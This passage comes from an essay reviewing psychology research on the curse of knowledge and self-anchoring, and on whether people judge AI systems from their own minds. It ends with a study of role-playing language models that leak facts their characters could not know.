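This argument doesn't rule out that people reach their answers by weighing both views. Under time pressure the answers moved to 44 and 83 percent, outside the ranges, while the ranges hardly changed. Epley and colleagues conclude that people who give a range use a different mental process from people who give a single answer. But if so, they may also weigh the two views differently. The answers and ranges also came from different people, so nobody observed an individual stopping at the edge of their own range.

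### Rival explanations

Even if serial adjustment explains most of the 17-point gap, it doesn't explain why the ranges differed by 5 points. Contamination, the rival account Yudkowsky mentions, could explain this. Knowing that Tom hated the comedian may make his words themselves seem more sarcastic, so it seems more plausible that anyone would hear them that way.

If people stop adjusting too soon, more time and better incentives should help. If their knowledge has already changed how the message seems to them, extra time should help only when they realize this and allow for it. The experiments on time and money favor the first account, serial adjustment, but the shift in the ranges suggests that the second, contamination, also contributes.

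Another objection is that using yourself as evidence about others is often correct. Robyn Dawes pointed out that your own reaction is a sample of one, and one person is better than none. Suppose you know nothing about how popular a new drink is, so that every share *p* of people who like it, from 0 to 1, is equally probable. You try it and like it. The probability that the next person will like it is then

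∫*p*² d*p* ÷ ∫*p* d*p* = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

Someone who disliked it should say 1/3, so the two of you differ by 33 percentage points even though neither has made a mistake. Stephen Hoch found in 1987 that many people would have predicted others' opinions more accurately if they had projected *more*.

A commenter under *Illusion of Transparency* made a similar argument about an early version of the sarcasm experiments. In the experiment, Mark leaves June a message calling the restaurant she recommended "marvelous, just marvelous". When participants knew that his meal had been bad, 59 percent thought he was being sarcastic and that June would notice. When they knew it had been good, only 3 percent expected her to hear sarcasm. The commenter pointed out that Mark and June know each other, so if he meant to be sarcastic, he probably had reason to think she would notice. His intention is therefore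 evidence about how she will take the message.

This is a good defense of those participants, but it doesn't cover the emails. The question about the emails concerned 100 readers, with nothing to suggest they were Tom's friends. The experimenters also chose who got which background story, so a participant's own reading wasn't a random sample of other people's readings. Rational projection predicts no gap in that case. It also predicts that when you know how several strangers answered a question, you will give your own answer no more weight than each of theirs. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that people give their own answer more weight.

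Falk Lieder and colleagues accept that people adjust in steps and stop early, but argue that this can be a sensible use of limited time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that your own view is 32 points away from the right answer and each step halves the error. If each point of error costs you 1 and each step costs 5, the totals are:

| Steps | Remaining error | Cost of steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
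| 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 19 |

It is best to stop after two steps and accept an error of 8 points, because the third step takes more effort than the improvement is worth. If mistakes mattered twice as much, the third step would be worth taking. This account therefore predicts that people will correct more when accuracy is rewarded and less when they are in a hurry. The simple rule of stopping at the first plausible answer also predicts this, but for a different reason, since a person following that rule stops even when another step would be easy and valuable.

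The cola and sarcasm experiments don't show which of these is right, since nobody measured how much effort a step takes. A sensible stopping rule also only helps people who realize they might be wrong. Lau and colleagues describe a study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60 percent of the patients, the incoming intern didn't pick up what the departing intern considered most important, but both thought the handover had gone well. The stakes were high enough to justify more effort, but the interns had no sign that they needed it.

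### What helps

Taking your time and having a reason to be accurate are the remedies with the most direct support, although the evidence for each comes mainly from one small experiment. Having attention to spare also seems to help. Keysar reports that listeners in the director task were much more self-centered when they had to remember five sets of numbers than when they had to remember two. In another version, adults looked at an object hidden from the director as quickly as children did, but after looking at it, children reached for it 51 percent of the time and adults 21 percent. Adults seem to differ from children mainly in how well they correct, so people may be able to learn to correct.

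Warnings are less effective. Keysar and Henly's speakers knew that the sentences were ambiguous, but still overestimated how often listeners understood them. Stressing that the hidden objects were irrelevant and giving people feedback reduced the bias in the director task, but Keysar's group never eliminated it this way.

The email experiment suggests working out a plausible range first and then choosing a value nearer the middle. This might remove much of the gap, but nobody in that experiment tried it. Epley and colleagues gave the two tasks to different people because stating a range might affect the answer. Another approach, suggested by the results for overhearers, is to ask somebody else whether your message is clear. Even someone who knows what you mean may judge this better than you do, because they didn't say it.

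Waiting until you feel unsure to ask won't work well, because confidence is a poor guide to whether you and the other person understood each other. Among the pairs who shared a language in the 2022 study, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.23 for speakers and 0.17 for listeners. On 61 percent of the phrases, both people thought they had succeeded, so neither would have had a reason to ask, but they were wrong about half the time.

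Having the other person tell you what they understood is safer, but their reply can be ambiguous too. Lau and colleagues tell the story of a Y. Bassok, who called a travel agent to reserve a ticket. When she asked for his first initial and last name, he said "Y", which she heard as "why", and she replied, "Because we need it for the reservation." He realized what had happened, explained that Y was his initial, and spelled out his last name. She heard the final letters, "O.K.", as the word "okay", said OK back, and sent him a ticket for Y. Bass.

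## Whether people judge AI systems from their own minds

Yudkowsky's 2007 post mentions AI only to suggest that a machine might build a separate visual cortex for picturing what a human sees. The post doesn't discuss how people model AI. Yudkowsky took up that question in later writing, with an argument that goes well beyond the hidden-candle experiment.

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky argues that a human brain is far too complicated to predict from an understanding of how it works, so you make your own brain imitate it instead. If your neighbor is furious with you, you take on a weaker version of his anger and his beliefs, and see what they would make you do. This method, which Yudkowsky calls empathic inference, more or less works because your neighbor's brain has the same machinery as yours with different settings. He thinks it fails for a mind with emotions you have never felt,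 just as you can't set your visual cortex to see in four spatial dimensions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) explains why humans share so much machinery. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so evolution can build complex machinery only from parts that nearly everybody already has. No such constraint makes AI designs resemble humans or each other. Any two of them, he writes, might be less similar to each other than "you are to a petunia".

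*Anthropomorphic Optimism* defines the resulting mistake as expecting your brain to predict something that works so differently from a brain that you have no grounds for expecting this. Yudkowsky's example is a group of biologists before 1966 who believed that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid running out of prey. When Michael Wade later created laboratory conditions that should have favored such restraint, the adult insects ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, which a person looking for a way to keep numbers down would never consider. Yudkowsky adds that people who hear that an AI need not think like them rarely drop their conclusion, and instead look for a new reason why any AI would have to agree with them.

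This problem differs from the one in the director task. A listener who reaches for the hidden candle knows everything needed to find the right one but corrects too little, whereas someone imagining a mind with unfamiliar emotions may not know which way to correct. The starting point also differs. If you expect an overworked AI to resent its owners, you are probably drawing on what you know about people in general rather than on how you feel today.

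### Wants as well as knowledge

The experiments with candles and sarcastic messages were about what other people know, but Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with what an AI would want. The best evidence that people also misjudge wants this way comes from Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (2000). They gave coffee mugs to about half of 61 students and asked these owners for the lowest price they would accept, and the other students for the highest price they would pay. On average, owners wanted $5.40 and buyers offered $1.56. But owners guessed that buyers would pay $2.93, and buyers guessed that owners would accept $4.06. Both groups' guesses were only about two thirds of the way from their own price to the other group's.

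In a second experiment, with 43 students, some guessed the other group's price before giving their own, so they couldn't have been sticking close to a number they had just written down. Their guesses were no better. Offering $2 for an accurate guess didn't help much either, although a reward had improved people's estimates in the cola experiment. That result fits contamination better than serial adjustment, but 43 students are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

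People's own tastes seem to matter less when they choose gifts. In one set of experiments, participants expected others to appreciate the gifts they liked themselves. But when they had clues to a recipient's favorite color, they didn't choose a color closer to their own favorite, though they took longer to decide when the recipient's taste differed from theirs. The students with the mugs had no clues about any particular buyer or owner, which may be why their own feelings influenced them more.

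People often have just as little to go on when they guess what an AI will do, but the mug experiment doesn't fully apply to that case. Van Boven and colleagues traced part of the error to people misjudging how they would feel in the other role. An owner can try to imagine not having a mug, and could check the answer by giving it away, but there may be no fact about how that owner would feel as a language model.

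### Minds that seem alien

People may not start from their own view when judging an AI. Epley and colleagues (2004) expected people to start from their own view mainly when they have to work out what somebody thinks. They expected this to happen less with close friends, whose views people already know, and with radically different groups, for whom people may consider their own view irrelevant or think of a stereotype first. AI could fall into the second group, since films have given most people a stereotype of the cold, logical machine.

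Three years later, Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of anthropomorphism in which people do start from the human case. They learn about themselves and other people earlier, and in much more detail, than about any animal or machine, so this knowledge comes to mind first. They then correct their first judgment if they know something better and have a reason to use it. In the theory, people are also more motivated to anthropomorphize when they want to understand or predict something puzzling, and when they are lonely.

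The two positions are compatible, since people might start from the human case less often for an AI without stopping entirely. But the 2007 theory groups self-knowledge with knowledge of humans in general, and only relying on self-knowledge is self-anchoring. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare people who find different things hard. If people who find algebra hard expect an AI to struggle with it, and people who find it easy don't, they are judging the AI from their own minds. If everyone expects the AI to struggle with whatever most people find hard, they may just be treating it as a typical human.

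Yudkowsky's main experimental evidence has this ambiguity. In 1996, Justin Barrett and Frank Keil studied people who firmly believed that God could be in several places at once. When these people retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about Uncomp, a computer with sensors covering the whole earth, and did the same to a lesser extent. People evidently humanize a mind even when they believe it is nothing like a human one. But everybody can be in only one place at a time, so the experiment can't show whether they were thinking of themselves or of people in general. Stories also normally tell one event after another, which may have encouraged people to retell them that way.

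Some people treat an AI opponent differently from a human one. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) used a game in which everyone picks a number and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. If all the players reason this through, they all pick zero. Participants picked zero more often against language models than against people, especially if they were good at strategic reasoning. Of the eleven participants who picked zero against the models, six explained that a model could reason its way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate, because players who all pick zero share the prize.

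The stereotype that machines are logical would explain this, but so would self-anchoring. Good reasoners may start from their own answer, zero, adjust it for human opponents they expect not to reason that far, and see no need to adjust it for a model. A sample of eleven people is too small to tell which explanation is right.

A chatbot's wording is another source of anthropomorphism. When it writes "I think" or "I'm sorry", readers may respond as they would to a person, without consulting their own minds. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. It's reasonable to have more confidence in a colleague who can explain something at length, but that confidence depends on the text and not on what the reader privately knows or feels.

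### Projecting human difficulty

The common habit of judging AI systems from human minds is a problem only if it misleads people. Otherwise, it is a useful shortcut. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge an AI's ability by what humans find easy or hard. When an AI fails at something easy for a person, people conclude that it is poor overall and may stop using a system that would have helped them. Raux explained on the podcast Colloquy that people's expectations of other humans were fairly accurate. They expected AI to do worse on harder problems too, but in this experiment it didn't, so they overestimated it on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones.

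Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people seeing a model get one question right or wrong and predicting how it would do on another. When mistakes would be serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because success on one question had made people trust the model with others that it got wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also overestimated AI systems relative to themselves, which you wouldn't expect if they were starting from their own ability and correcting too little.

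The closest thing to self-anchoring in this research concerns images. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people use their own perception to infer what an AI can see. They therefore distrust a detector that misses something they can spot easily, and underestimate its reliability. But most people find the same images easy, so judging an AI by one's own perception usually gives the same prediction as judging it by human perception in general.

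In a more recent experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. If people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, errors on simple diagrams should have put them off more than errors on complex ones, but the experiment did not find this effect.

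Average bids fell as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on complex ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a difference of about five cents, so they may have missed a smaller effect. On a questionnaire, people who had seen errors on simple diagrams did expect AI to be slightly less useful than those who had seen errors on complex ones.

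Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a pattern of errors unlike a human's if it is clear enough, just as nobody distrusts a calculator for excelling at arithmetic and doing nothing else. Participants saw the diagrams in rough order of difficulty, followed by a summary of the results, which made the pattern unusually easy to learn. If Anthis and colleagues are right, people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI mainly when they have little other evidence, and they correct for this quite well when they have more.

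### Does the resemblance help?

Yudkowsky's argument from the variety of possible minds is less persuasive for language models than for AI in general. Developers train these models on an enormous amount of human writing rather than picking designs at random, so a prediction based on what a person would write has a good chance of being right. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about working with AI, makes a practical version of this point in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He knows current systems have no feelings, but finds them easiest to work with if he thinks of them as an alien person rather than a machine.

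Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested language models in economics experiments designed for people. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the models changed strategy depending on whether they had just won or lost, as people do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, the models cooperated more when the players might meet again, again as people do. But the models followed these patterns more rigidly than people and responded less when the situation changed.

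The human mind is an informative starting point for judging AI systems, but you still have to correct for the differences, and it is hard to guess the right correction from your own mind. You can easily imagine knowing less than you do, but it is much harder to imagine having your own habits without your usual sense of when to drop them.

People can also correct too far. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "mechanomorphism" for the mistake of treating an AI as a mere machine and denying it abilities it has. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, because chess takes intuition and imagination. In 1996 the IBM computer Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match, still convinced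 that the computer drifted without a concrete goal, but lost the next one in 1997.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard Kasparov's mistake about Deep Blue as another kind of anthropomorphism. They think he imagined a human player without intuition and expected gaps in the machine's play where intuition was needed. Deep Blue found many of the moves a human would find by intuition by searching an enormous number of positions. A commenter under *Humans in Funny Suits* had similarly said of Star Trek's unemotional Vulcans that a human with something missing is easier to imagine than a human with something added.

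### Models that play someone who knows less

Language models are now test subjects for the question Yudkowsky raised about AI in 2007. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether a model playing a character can avoid using knowledge the character lacks. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said. The model understands the Spanish sentence in its input, but it should write a reply from a character who doesn't.

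Each of the 480 scenes had a twin with a different object and place. Zhang took the percentage of replies that gave away the scene's own secret and subtracted the percentage that named the twin's, so that lucky guesses would cancel out. These are the results, in percentage points, when the companion asked what the speakers had said:

| Model | Speech in a language the character doesn't know | Speech the character can't hear |
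|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models with downloadable weights | 82 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Most of the models that leaked had understood the scene. When Zhang asked directly whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 downloadable models answered correctly for at least 87 percent of scenes, and they leaked just as much in the scenes they got right. One character complained, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

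This looks like the human curse of knowledge, but it may have a different cause. Zhang suggests that the models are continuing a story the way stories usually go, and novelists often translate foreign speech for the reader. Models leaked almost as much when they wrote the line in the role of the scene's author. Extra reasoning should help if the problem is an unfinished correction. It made little difference to most of the downloadable models, but it reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's leak in the unknown-language scenes from 26 points to 3.

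The models' failures also depended on details that would hardly affect a person. Changing only the layout of the scene information raised one model's leak from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a new set of scenes. Someone who had seen that model keep a secret and expected it to be as reliable as a discreet friend would have been badly wrong.

The most reliable remedy resembles Yudkowsky's separate visual cortex. Before the model writes anything, a program replaces each event the character couldn't perceive with whatever the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." In a second set of scenes, which included hidden actions and private messages, this reduced the average leak in the downloadable models from 61 points to zero, and characters could still report what they were entitled to know. It's easy to edit a model's input this way, but people can't remove a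 fact from their own brains while they work out what a friend thinks.

However, the program needs an accurate record of who perceived what. When the models had to list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list, the leak fell by about 65 percent on average. Some models wrote lists that left out the secret and then leaked almost nothing, but one included the secret in 91 percent of its lists for foreign speech. Editing the input also can't remove what a model learned in training. A model playing a medieval doctor would still have its knowledge of bacteria, however carefully the program edited the scene.
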